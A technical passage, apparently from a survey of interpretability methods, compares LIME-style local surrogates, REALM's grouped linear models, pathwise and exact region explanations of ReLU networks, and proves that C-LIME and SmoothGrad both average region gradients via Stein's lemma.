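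By default, the LIME package hides a superpixel by filling it with its own average colour. The differences ξ_u − ξ̄_u then sum to zero within each superpixel, so if a model puts the same weight on every pixel in a patch, LIME gives that patch a weight of zero, however bright it is. A patch of plain white snow would look the same before and after LIME hid it. The wolf explanations come from the 2016 paper, which describes greying superpixels out. With the default fill, LIME might have missed a smooth patch of snow.

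Real image networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui asked whether they could still predict LIME's weights by replacing λ_u with the gradient at the input. They give two reasons why this can fail. The slope of the model's output may change repeatedly between the original image and the fully hidden one, so the slope at the original image may not predict the overall change. And when the model is very confident, its gradient can be close to zero even though hiding the object would change the prediction completely. They illustrate both with plots of the output of Google's Inception V3 along such paths.

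They got closer by averaging the gradient at 20 points along the straight path between the two images, a method known as integrated gradients, and adding up the results within each superpixel. To compare this with LIME, they took each method's five highest-ranked superpixels and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a 12-layer network, both on small images. On larger photographs it fell to 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for Inception V3, where chance would give about 0.05. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share between two and three of their five superpixels. The values of the weights agreed less well than the rankings.

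### Is LIME local?

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) argues that reweighting samples from the whole range of the data is not enough to make tabular LIME local, because features that matter everywhere can still hide those that matter only near the input.

They demonstrated the problem with a random forest trained on "half-moons", a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The true class boundary winds between the crescents. LIME's linear boundaries for three inputs in different places all had similar slopes, which followed the overall layout of the data rather than the nearest stretch of the true boundary.

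Their own method, Local Surrogate, first searches outwards from the input until it finds a point that the model puts in another class. It then draws samples evenly from a ball around that point. To score each method, they drew new points from a small ball around the input, with a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest data point, and measured how well the surrogate reproduced the model's classes there. The scores are AUCs, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

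| Data | LIME, default | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Laugel and colleagues chose the narrower kernel for each dataset to get the best result, but it still helped little outside the toy example. The measure favours their method, Local Surrogate, because it scores agreement on classes and Local Surrogate samples where the class changes. Local Surrogate is therefore well suited to explaining what would flip a decision, but less clearly suited to explaining the score an input received. Even so, default LIME's scores on the credit and news data are low for a method meant to explain a model locally.

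A defender of LIME can answer that "local" need not mean "geometrically close". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes locality as an assumption about which altered inputs should represent realistic alternatives to the original. It gives the example of MAPLE, which fits its linear model to training data and uses an ensemble of trees to decide which rows count as neighbours. On this view, default LIME compares an applicant with applicants in general, which is a reasonable comparison to want as long as the user knows that LIME is making it.

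A surrogate can be inaccurate near an input even when the samples are centred on it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on half-moons data and explained 50 points on its decision boundary. For each point, Burger drew Gaussian samples centred on it with a standard deviation of 1 and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs. The mean squared error in probability was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the point. Only about 4% of such samples fall that close, so a poor fit there can have little effect on the overall error. A surrogate with a good average score may therefore fit badly at the input it is meant to explain.

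### Sampling closer to the input

With many features, samples near the input are rare even when LIME doesn't use bins. About 39% of Gaussian samples fall within one standard deviation of the centre when there are two features, but only about one in 5,800 when there are ten. Reweighting the samples cannot fix this, because a narrow kernel leaves almost none of them to fit.

LEMON, a later sampler, avoids the problem by building the kernel into the sampling. It picks a random direction from the input and then a random distance, chosen so that the density of samples at each distance matches the weight LIME's kernel would have given them. Every sample then has equal weight, and the program uses none of its queries on points that the kernel would have discounted. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among the variants that improve LIME's sampling.

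Gaudel and colleagues' S-LIME also samples directly, and extends the idea to images. LIME can only show or hide a superpixel, so a perturbed image can be no closer to the original than one with a single superpixel missing. If the kernel is very narrow, nearly all the weight falls on the original image and the fit reduces to a constant. S-LIME can fade a superpixel partly towards black, so its samples can be as close to the original as the user likes. As the samples get closer, the linear model's coefficients approach the gradient with respect to the amount of fading.

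Gaudel and colleagues compared S-LIME and LIME, using the best neighbourhood width for each. On Compas, a dataset about criminal reoffending, they explained a logistic regression whose important features they knew. S-LIME found all of these features and LIME found 52%. For a neural network with one hidden layer on the same data, S-LIME's R² was 0.79 and LIME's was 0.31. The R² figures are weaker evidence, since each method is scored on its own neighbourhood and a smaller one is easier to fit. For a random forest, both methods had an R² of 0.30, as one would expect if sampling closer to the input does not help when the model is flat there.

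Better-placed samples can still be impossible inputs. Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical columns of census data and found that 73% of the resulting people broke a basic rule, such as that capital gains can't be negative. Preserving the correlations between columns made no difference. Most people in the data have capital gains and losses of exactly zero, so random noise makes each value negative about half the time. Burger also tried drawing from the 150 real records closest to the input. This avoids impossible people but requires access to a dataset, whereas LIME originally appealed because it needed only queries to the model.

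## The case for grouping regions

The linear formula that exactly matches the network in one region may hold over only a tiny area, while a single linear formula fitted across many regions can miss most of what the network does there. A third approach uses several linear formulas, each covering many regions.

In the running example, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3, the best single line has a slope of −0.16 and a root-mean-square error of 0.45, hardly better than the 0.48 from predicting the average output every time. Splitting the range at 1 and fitting a line to each half cuts the error to 0.10. The right-hand line is the exact map, 2 − x. The left-hand line, 0.25 + 0.5x, covers two regions, so its slope at x = 0.9 is 0.5 instead of the exact 1, but the sign is right.

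A poor choice of groups loses much of this gain. Splitting at 0 instead puts 0.9 in the same group as the downward slope. That group's line has a slope of −0.48, which has the wrong sign at 0.9, and the overall error is 0.31. Under either split, the merged regions differ in the state of one hidden unit, so counting the units that differ would not show which split is better.

### How REALM works

Sudjianto and colleagues merged regions to shorten their tables. In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) base their whole method on grouping because they consider explanations like Re3's, which may each apply to only one input, hard to compare.

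REALM begins with distillation, which trains a second network (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher). For tabular data, the teacher has hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the student has a single hidden layer of 256. When the task is to predict a number, training minimises 0.7 times the student's squared error against the teacher's output plus 0.3 times its squared error against the true value. A single hidden layer reduces the number of possible regions, but 256 units and 19 inputs still allow more than 10²⁸.

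The next step sorts the student's activation patterns into K groups. Each group k has a centre μ_k, with one number for each of the n hidden units. If s_j is 1 when unit j is on and 0 when it is off, the distance from an input to the centre is

D_k(x) = (1/n) Σ_j w_j (s_j − μ_kj)²

where w_j is 1 for units that are off and a larger number, 2 or 10 depending on the dataset, for units that are on. The input's share in group k is

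π_k(x) = exp(−βD_k(x)) / Σ_i exp(−βD_i(x)).

Training moves the centres to reduce the average distance. Meanwhile, β rises, so each input ends up almost entirely in one group. D_k depends on x only through the activation pattern, so every group is a union of whole regions of the student.

Cheng and colleagues then fit one linear model e_k per group, with a penalty on large weights. REALM's prediction is Σ π_k(x)e_k(x), which is usually close to the output of a single linear model. If a group in a tabular dataset has too few training rows, Cheng and colleagues add synthetic rows and label them with the teacher. They also train a linear classifier, the explanatory gate, to predict an input's group from its features. The gate's weights show why an input belongs to a group, and the weights of the group's linear model show how the input's features affect the prediction.

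For California house prices, the weight on house age is +0.74 in one group and −0.33 in another, a difference that a single linear model would not show. For images, the weights apply to features that the student's convolutional layer learned, so they are harder to interpret than weights on named columns.

### What grouping costs in accuracy

Two of the tests involve predicting a number. Bike Sharing asks for the number of bicycles rented in an hour, given the time and the weather. California Housing asks for the median house value in a district. These are the root-mean-square errors on test data, averaged over five runs:

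| Model | Bike Sharing | California Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with a Lasso penalty | 203.5 | 0.830 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 |
| Student network | 90.4 | 0.525 |
| Teacher network | 89.5 | 0.515 |

REALM closes 54% of the gap between linear regression and the teacher on Bike Sharing and 70% on California Housing. Its error is still 59% higher than the teacher's on the first dataset and 18% higher on the second. Nearly all of this extra error comes from replacing the distilled student with one linear model per group, since the student is almost as accurate as the teacher.

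REALM had lower errors than SEE-Net and MLM, two earlier methods that also use a network to form groups and fit linear models to them. But both earlier methods did worse than plain linear regression on Bike Sharing, so beating them there proves little. Cheng and colleagues ran a better test by replacing each group's linear model with the group's average outcome. Accuracy fell on all six of their datasets, so the linear models add accuracy beyond what the grouping provides.

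### How many groups

The results above use 50 groups for Bike Sharing and 150 for California Housing. When Cheng and colleagues varied the number of groups from 5 to 200, the Bike Sharing error was lowest at 10 groups, where it averaged 134.7, and rose after that. The evidence for exactly 10 is weak, because the standard deviation across runs was 14.0 and the improvement over 50 groups was only 7.6. On California Housing, the error kept falling up to 200 groups.

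With 150 groups, California Housing averages 88 training rows per group, and REALM adds synthetic rows to any group with fewer than 100 until it reaches that number. A reader would also have 150 formulas to choose from, each with eight weights. The gate does not help much with that choice. Its AUC for predicting group membership was 0.738, compared with 0.988 on Bike Sharing.

Cheng and colleagues also tried letting the gate assign inputs to groups and refitting the linear models to those groups. The whole model is then readable, since one set of linear weights selects the group and another makes the prediction. Accuracy improved slightly on both datasets. The improvement on California Housing is surprising because the gate reproduced the original groups poorly. It suggests that the groups there do not have to follow the network's activation patterns closely to be useful.

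More groups can also make an explanation less stable, because a small change in the input may move it to a different group. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound for a simplified case. Each group has a list of weights v_k, and an input belongs to the group with the highest score v_k · x. Let m be the gap between the highest score and the next one, and let B be the greatest length that any v_k can have. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every feature, the probability that the input changes group is at most

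exp(−½ [m/(2σB) − √(2 log(K − 1))]²)

as long as the expression in square brackets is positive. If it is not, the bound gives no information.

The noise shifts the gap between two scores by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of at most 2σB. The input changes group if the noise raises any of the other K − 1 scores enough relative to the highest score. The largest of these K − 1 relative increases averages at most 2σB√(2 log(K − 1)), which gives the second term. When m is 8σB, for example, the bound is 16% for 10 groups, 48% for 50 and 70% for 150.

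The gap needed for any guarantee grows with the square root of a logarithm, so it is only 1.5 times as large with 150 groups as with 10. Splitting the data is a bigger problem. In the same simplified setting, with equally sized groups, the smallest true weight that the fit can reliably detect grows with √K, so it is 3.9 times as large for the same increase in groups.

Both results assume that the true groups are known, that the data are exactly linear within each one, and that only some of the features matter. REALM has to find its groups, and its linear models are approximations that keep nearly all the features. The bound on switching also holds m fixed as K grows, although adding groups would usually bring the boundaries closer to an input. The bound is a reason to expect a trade-off, but a user cannot choose the number of groups from it.

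### Explaining a replacement

REALM gives up exactness so that each formula covers more inputs. The student replaces the teacher, and the group models then replace the student's exact maps. Except for the synthetic rows, Cheng and colleagues fit the group models to the true outcomes in the data, not to either network's output. If the teacher has learned a false relationship, REALM's weights may therefore show the correct one and hide the fault.

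The errors in the table also measure distance from the true outcomes, so they do not show how closely REALM matches the teacher. They do set a minimum for the mismatch, because two models with root-mean-square errors of 142.3 and 89.5 on the same data must have a root-mean-square difference of at least 52.8 bicycles per hour. That is a large discrepancy for anyone who wants to know why the teacher made a particular prediction.

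Deploying REALM in place of the network removes the problem, because REALM's formulas then describe the model that makes the predictions, but it reduces accuracy. A less drastic option is to simplify the network itself. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) does this by removing units that are almost always off, merging similar units and fixing units that are almost always on. The edited network also replaces the original, but it is still a ReLU network with exact maps, and it has fewer regions.

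### Fixing only some of the units

In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) cover several regions at once by ignoring part of the activation pattern. They choose a connected set of hidden units, which they call a path. If the path has at least one unit in every layer, they multiply the weights along each route through the chosen units and add up the results. The resulting formula applies wherever all the chosen units are on, whether or not the other units are on.

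In the running example, the path through the first unit has the formula x and covers every input above 0, which includes two regions. The path through the second unit has the formula 2 − 2x and covers every input above 1. Where both units are on, the two formulas add up to the exact map, 2 − x.

To explain a class, the method works backwards from the last hidden layer and keeps the units that most favour that class. Lim and colleagues argue that this gives a clearer explanation than the exact map, which mixes evidence for and against. In their example, a small network has the exact map 5 − 2x₁ at the input (1, 4). The feature x₂ has no weight because one unit adds it and another subtracts it. The path through the supporting unit gives 1 − x₁ + x₂, where x₂ has a weight of 1.

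This reveals a contribution that cancels out in the exact map, but it can mislead a user who wants to know what would change the output. A small increase in x₂ does not change the network's output. The path's formula also gives 4 at this input, while the network outputs 3. A pathwise explanation is exact for part of the computation, but the part it omits may matter just as much.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, an image network, using ten classes of photographs. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance, and the deletion test removes them from the original in the same order. With a good explanation, the network's performance should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion. Pathwise explanations scored 0.936 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.179 for deletion, where lower is better. The exact map's contributions,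 weight times pixel value, scored 0.883 and 0.215.

Pathwise explanations had the best insertion score of the seven methods tested, but two others did better on deletion. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, the exact contributions won the deletion test, 0.142 to 0.239. Both tests change many pixels, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurately either method describes the network close to the input.

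### Describing a whole area exactly

An explanation can cover a wide area exactly if it lists every region in that area. Dethise and Canini, in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* (2024), do this with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for problems where some variables must be whole numbers. The user defines an area of the input space with linear inequalities. The program represents each hidden unit by a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and adds constraints that link the units as the network does.

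A solver then looks for an activation pattern that occurs in the area. The program computes that pattern's exact map and boundaries, excludes the pattern, and runs the solver again until no patterns remain. Unlike OpenBox, this search finds every region in the chosen area, to within the solver's numerical precision. The search uses logits, but softmax preserves their order, so it can establish which class is most probable at every point.

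Dethise and Canini applied this to Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video. It has 25 inputs, 896 hidden units and six possible bit rates. They fixed 23 of the inputs at their average values and mapped the network's choices for every combination of the other two, the amount of video in the buffer and the connection speed. The chosen bit rate never fell as conditions improved, but it jumped from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second without passing through 1,200. Sampling could have suggested that the network skips 1,200, but could not have ruled out a small area where the network chooses it. This result holds only with the 23 inputs at their averages, and the network may behave differently when they change.

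Another test used a small network trained on a function that depends on different features in each of four quadrants. The exact maps mostly ranked the right features highest, but in several areas they showed that the network gave more weight to a feature the function ignores there. In those areas, the network had not learned the function correctly. REALM's linear models might well miss such errors, because their weights come mainly from the true outcomes.

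A complete list of regions can be too long to read, so Dethise and Canini also average the weights across an area, counting each region in proportion to its volume. They used these averages to select features for new networks. On a credit dataset, a network with all 24 features classified 74.0% of test cases correctly, compared with 68.4% for one with the top 12 features and 68.0% for one with only the top feature. The top 12 therefore left out useful information, and the eleven features after the first added only 0.4 percentage points.

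The search is the method's main limitation. It took between a few seconds and a few minutes in Dethise and Canini's examples, but the solving time has no upper limit, and they say the method is unsuitable for image or language models.

### Surrogates that bend

Sampling methods can also fit several pieces instead of a single line. HF-LIME, from *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026), draws samples around the input in the same way as LEMON and then fits a spline model called MARS. This model is a weighted sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x_j − t) and max(0, t − x_j), where x_j is one feature and t is the value at which the hinge bends. The sum can also include products of hinges.

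These hinges have the same shape as a ReLU. The running example is a sum of two of them, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), so MARS could reproduce it exactly. With several inputs, the match is weaker because a hidden unit usually switches when a weighted sum of features crosses a threshold, while each hinge bends at a value of one feature.

Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five tabular datasets, three types of model and six neighbourhood widths. They measured the root-mean-square error between the surrogate's probabilities and the model's on 50,000 new samples from the same neighbourhood. On average, the error was 32% lower than LEMON's and 64.8% lower than LIME's. The comparison with LEMON is more informative because LEMON uses the same sampling with a straight-line fit. The improvement over LIME combines the benefits of bending and better sampling.

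The 32% is also an average over very different models. Against LEMON, the reduction was 47% for random forests, 26% for naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) and 23% for neural networks. For neural networks at LIME's default width it was only about 4%, and on the breast cancer data the error rose from 0.228 to 0.287. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to regions, since HF-LIME fits probabilities and its hinges can follow the curve of the softmax.

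HF-LIME then summarizes the fitted model with one number per feature, the sum of the coefficients of the hinges that involve that feature. In the running example this gives 1 − 2 = −1 at every input, including x = 0.9, where the slope is +1. The summary can therefore have the wrong sign even when the surrogate fits perfectly. A user would have to look at the hinges, or at least at which ones are active for the input.

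Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a different flexible surrogate. They fit a decision tree to the samples, convert it into a small neural network with gradual splits, and train it further. For a network with four hidden layers on California Housing, this surrogate reached an R² of 0.960, compared with 0.297 for a linear one. On another housing dataset, the linear surrogate did better, with an R² of 0.865 compared with 0.713. Flexibility can also reduce stability. On images of handwritten digits, the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations of the same input was 0.980 with the linear surrogate and 0.816 with the tree-based one.

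Sampling can also produce explanations that many inputs share. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, start with several hundred local explanations and select a few that together match the model on as many inputs as possible. Finding the best selection is computationally hard, so they add one explanation at a time, choosing the one that covers the most additional inputs. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a given number of explanations. In several of their tests, five linear models matched the original model's outputs on new data about as well as the full set of 500, or better.

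Seppäläinen and colleagues measure error against the model's own outputs, so their results are more direct evidence of faithfulness than REALM's. Their procedure also accepts gradients as local explanations. For a ReLU network with a single numerical output, the selected formulas can then be exact maps that the network uses, though each is also applied to inputs outside its own region. A new input gets the formula assigned to the nearest training input, and the selection does not ensure that inputs sharing a formula lie close together.

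## How a sampled fit averages the maps of many regions

REALM and ExplainReduce deliberately use the same formula for several regions. A linear model fitted to perturbed copies of an input does something similar without a grouping step, because it uses one set of weights for copies that land in different regions. For a simplified version of LIME, those weights exactly equal the average of the region maps' weights, with each region counted in proportion to the probability that a perturbed copy lands in it.

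*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) defines C-LIME, short for "continuous LIME", a simplified version of LIME for inputs whose features are all continuous. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs the model on each noisy copy of the input, and fits a linear function plus a constant by ordinary least squares. It uses no bins, distance weights, feature selection or penalty.

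### The fitted slope is a covariance

Let x be the input, a a noisy copy of it, and E the average over all the copies that the noise can produce. With unlimited samples, C-LIME chooses the constant c and the weights w that minimise

E[(f(a) − c − w·(a − x))²].

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = E[f(a)], because the noise a − x averages to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

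E[(a − x)(a − x)ᵀ] w = E[(a − x) f(a)].

The noise in each feature has variance σ² and is independent of the noise in the others, so the matrix on the left is σ² times the identity. The right-hand side is the covariance between the noisy input and the output. Therefore

w = Cov(a, f(a)) / σ².

This step uses only the model's outputs, so it holds for a random forest as well as for a neural network.

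### Stein's lemma turns the covariance into an average gradient

Stein's lemma, a result in probability theory, states that for Gaussian a and a suitable function f,

Cov(a, f(a)) = σ² E[∇f(a)],

where ∇f is the gradient. Dividing by σ² shows that C-LIME's weights equal the average gradient over the neighbourhood.

The proof for one input is short. Let q(a) be the Gaussian density centred on x. Its derivative is q′(a) = −(a − x)q(a)/σ², so the fitted slope is

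Cov(a, f(a)) / σ² = −∫ f(a) q′(a) da.

Now integrate by parts over each region separately. A region that runs from s to t contributes

(slope in the region) × (probability of landing in it) + f(s)q(s) − f(t)q(t).

The last term reappears with a plus sign in the next region, which starts at t. The two cancel because f has the same value on both sides of the boundary. At the far ends, the density falls to zero quickly enough for the remaining terms to vanish, so only the average slope is left. With several inputs, the same argument applies to one feature at a time with the others held fixed, and the result is then averaged over the others.

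In a ReLU network, the gradient throughout a region R is that region's weights W_R, so the average gradient is a sum over regions:

w = Σ P(a lands in R) · W_R.

This is the region-averaged gradient. ReLU networks satisfy the lemma's conditions. Hansen (2017) notes in *A comment on Stein's unbiased risk estimate for reduced rank estimators* that it is enough for a function to be Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A ReLU network's output is continuous and it has finitely many regions, so the slope in the steepest region gives that multiple.

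### The running example at four widths

At x = 0.9, the exact slope of the running example is +1. The neighbourhood can reach three regions, and the probabilities follow from the Gaussian distribution:

| σ | a < 0 (slope 0) | 0 < a < 1 (slope +1) | a > 1 (slope −1) | Averaged slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.543 | 0.421 | 0.12 |
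| 1 | 0.184 | 0.356 | 0.460 | −0.10 |

Each averaged slope is the third column minus the fourth, so at σ = 1 it is 0.356 − 0.460 = −0.104. The averaged slope changes sign at about σ = 0.73. As σ grows further, the middle region's share shrinks towards zero and the averaged slope approaches −0.5, because half the copies land on the flat part and half on the downward-sloping part.

Calculating the covariance directly gives the same total but divides it differently between the regions. At σ = 1, copies in the middle region contribute −0.041 and copies in the right-hand region contribute −0.063, for a sum of −0.104. The middle region's contribution is negative even though the network's output rises there. This is because the direct calculation includes the proof's boundary term, f(1)q(1) = 0.397, which lowers the middle region's contribution (0.356 − 0.397 = −0.041) and raises the right-hand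 region's (−0.460 + 0.397 = −0.063).

For a network with one hidden layer, the average doesn't require a list of regions. Hidden unit i contributes the same weights whenever it is on, so only the probability that it is on matters. Suppose the unit has input weights u_i, output weight v_i and a weighted sum of z_i at x. The noise makes that sum Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖u_i‖, where ‖u_i‖ is the length of u_i, and the averaged weights are

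w = Σ v_i Φ(z_i / (σ‖u_i‖)) u_i,

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. For the running example at σ = 1, the formula gives 0.816 − 2 × 0.460 = −0.104 again. An exact region map uses the same sum with a 0 or a 1 in place of each Φ. In deeper networks, the sums in later layers are no longer Gaussian, so this formula does not carry over and sampling is the usual way to estimate the average.

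### SmoothGrad

A method for explaining image classifiers had been computing this average for several years before anyone proved its connection with LIME. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to clean up pictures of gradients, which tend to highlight scattered pixels that look random to people. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image n times, computes the gradient of the class score for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

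(1/n) Σ ∇f(x + noise).

For a ReLU network, each term in SmoothGrad's average is the weights of one region's exact linear map, so SmoothGrad with 50 samples averages the weights of at most 50 maps.

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the speckle comes from derivatives that change sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate this, they followed one pixel's derivatives along a short path between two images that look identical. The derivatives changed substantially, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. They allowed that the scattered pixels could instead be a faithful picture of what the network uses. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They chose both settings by eye, so the choices are not evidence of which noise width best describes the network.

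Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues shows that if C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same Gaussian noise, their explanations approach the same weights as the number of samples grows. The noise can differ between features or be correlated across them. If Σ is its covariance matrix, both methods approach Σ⁻¹Cov(a, f(a)), which reduces to the earlier formula when Σ is σ² times the identity. As above, the proof uses least squares for C-LIME and Stein's lemma for SmoothGrad.

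They checked the result on three classification tasks: classifying artificial data with two features, predicting bankruptcies among Polish companies from 15 features, and predicting whether visitors to a shopping site will buy something. With σ = 1, the average distance between the two methods' explanations shrank as the number of perturbed copies rose, and was close to zero by about 100 copies. The networks used ELU, an activation function that curves for negative inputs where ReLU is flat, so they had no exactly linear regions. The experiment therefore supports the equality of the two methods but does not test the sum over regions, which relies on the proof for ReLU networks.

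Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, present C-LIME and SmoothGrad as two ways of fitting a linear function in the same neighbourhood. C-LIME minimises the squared difference between the outputs of the linear function and the model. SmoothGrad minimises the squared difference between their gradients, so its weights are the mean of the model's gradients in that neighbourhood. Under Gaussian noise, the two methods give the same weights. As the width of the noise shrinks towards zero, both approach the ordinary gradient.

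SmoothGrad needs access to the network's gradients. C-LIME needs only the network's outputs, but fitting it by ordinary least squares requires at least one more sample than there are features. Google's Inception V3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so C-LIME on raw pixels would need at least 268,204 perturbed copies of one image, while Smilkov and colleagues used 50 for SmoothGrad on the same network.

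### The exact slope of a smoother function

The average gradient is also the exact gradient of f_σ(x) = E[f(a)], the network's average output over the neighbourhood of x. This function is a blurred version of the network, with every corner rounded off. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) show in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of f_σ.

With unlimited samples, C-LIME's fitted line has the value E[f(a)] = f_σ(x) at x, and its slope is the gradient of f_σ there, so the line is the tangent to the blurred network at x. It can be far from f, even near x. In the running example with σ = 0.5, the line passes through 0.60 at x = 0.9, where the network outputs 0.90.

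The fitted line's weights are a plain average of the exact maps' weights, but its constant is not an average of their constants. At σ = 0.5, the three regions' constants average 0.84, while the fitted line's constant is 0.49. Evaluating all three exact formulas at x = 0.9 and averaging the results gives 0.95. That calculation applies each formula at a point that may lie outside its region, whereas the fitted line depends on the network's output at each copy.

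Blurring makes an explanation less sensitive to small details of the network. If two networks' outputs never differ by more than ε, the covariance formula implies that their C-LIME weights differ by at most about 0.8ε/σ, but their exact maps can differ by any amount. For example, a zigzag with slopes of +10 and −10 can be so fine that its values stay between −0.001 and 0.001. Adding it to a network would shift almost every exact slope by 10, but would shift C-LIME's weights at σ = 0.1 by at most 0.008.

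In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that, for inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, any explanation method that has this kind of continuity and is linear in the model must compute a weighted total of the model's outputs, in which some weights may be negative. C-LIME's covariance has this form, with positive weights for copies above x and negative weights for copies below it. The exact gradient does not have this form, because the zigzag can change it completely while hardly changing any output.

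### Models that jump

The boundary terms in the proof cancel only if the function is continuous. If f jumps at a point t, the cancellation leaves behind the size of the jump times the Gaussian density at t. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) proves the corrected formula:

Cov(a, f(a)) / σ² = E[f′(a)] + Σ q(t) · (jump at t).

Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, and their version of Stein's lemma requires only that derivatives exist almost everywhere. Hansen showed that this condition is too weak with the counterexample of a step function, whose average gradient is zero even though its output covaries with its input. The theorem still holds for ReLU networks.

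C-LIME and SmoothGrad can disagree on decision trees with a linear formula in each leaf. Like ReLU networks, these trees are piecewise affine, but the formulas in neighboring leaves can give different values at their boundary. Take a tree that predicts x when x is below 1 and x − 1 when it is above. The slope is +1 in both leaves, so SmoothGrad returns +1 at every width. At x = 0.9, C-LIME returns −1.42 for σ = 0.1, 0.22 for σ = 0.5 and 0.60 for σ = 1. The first value is negative because a small increase in x can push the input over the split, where the prediction drops by 1. The drop does not affect SmoothGrad, which averages only the slopes within the leaves.

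A ReLU classifier's output also jumps between 0 and 1 at the decision boundary if the user explains the predicted class instead of a logit or a probability. SmoothGrad then returns zero for every feature, while C-LIME still finds the features that move inputs across the boundary.

Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same problem when they train robots in simulators, where contact between objects can make outcomes jump. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) uses a step function to show that averaged gradients can be wrong even when they have no variance. Every sampled gradient is zero, so a rerun gives the same wrong answer. Estimates computed from sampled outputs avoid this error but are much noisier. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) proposes using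 a test for nonsmooth areas to switch between the two types of estimate.

### Other ways to sample and fit

The Gaussian distribution is the only one for which the fitted slope always equals the plain average of the slopes at the sampled points. With other distributions, a fit to a continuous function of one input is still an average of its slopes, but with different weights. If the samples are spread evenly from x − h to x + h, integration by parts gives the slope at a point a the weight

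3(h² − (a − x)²) / (4h³).

This is a parabola that peaks at the input and falls to zero at the ends of the range. The fit therefore gives more weight to the middle of the range, where more of the function is rising. That is why the line fitted earlier to samples spread evenly from −0.1 to 1.9 had a slope of 0.14, while the plain average of the network's slopes over that range is only 0.05. With several features, the parabola applies only along the feature whose weight is being calculated, so the fit averages the regions differently for each feature.

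Zhou and colleagues build such choices into SmoothGrad. They multiply each gradient by a weighting function, called a kernel, and divide it by the density of the samples. The kernel determines the explanation that the method converges to, and the sampling distribution affects only how fast it converges. Using the parabola above as the kernel would make SmoothGrad match a least-squares fit to evenly spread samples.

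If the samples are Gaussian and centred on the input, distance weights of the kind LIME uses narrow the neighbourhood over which the fit averages. Multiplying a Gaussian density of width σ by a Gaussian kernel of width ν gives another Gaussian, with variance σ²ν²/(σ² + ν²), so the identity still holds for the narrower neighbourhood. With σ = 1 and ν = 0.75, the effective width is 0.6, and the running example's slope at 0.9 changes from −0.10 to +0.07.

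If the samples are not centred on the input, the kernel weights also move the neighbourhood. With bins turned off, the LIME package centres its Gaussian samples on the training mean by default. It measures distance in standard deviations, so the weighted samples follow a Gaussian whose centre lies a fraction ν²/(1 + ν²) of the way from the input to the mean. For a table with ten columns and the default kernel width ν, that fraction is 85%. The fitted weights are then mostly an average of gradients around a typical training row, rather than around the input the user asked about.

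A penalty on large weights shrinks the average. Agarwal and colleagues show that ridge regression replaces Σ⁻¹ in their formula with (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where λ is the penalty per sample and I is the identity matrix. When every feature has noise with standard deviation σ, the penalty multiplies every weight by σ²/(σ² + λ), so the ranking of the features stays the same. The LIME package's penalty of 1, spread over 5,000 equally weighted samples, gives λ = 0.0002. At σ = 0.1 this reduces the weights by only 2%, but at σ = 0.01 it reduces them to a third of their unpenalized size.

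Leaving features out of the fit doesn't distort the remaining weights when the features' noise is independent, but it can when the noise is correlated. Suppose a model's output is x₂, and the noise in x₁ and x₂ has equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. If feature selection drops x₂, the fit gives x₁ a weight of 0.8, even though the model doesn't use x₁.

### Probabilities and on/off features

The probabilities that LIME usually explains are continuous, so Stein's lemma still applies, but their gradient includes the slope of the softmax. If class k has probability p_k and logit weights W_k in the current region, the gradient of p_c is

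p_c (W_c − Σ p_k W_k), with the sum over all classes k.

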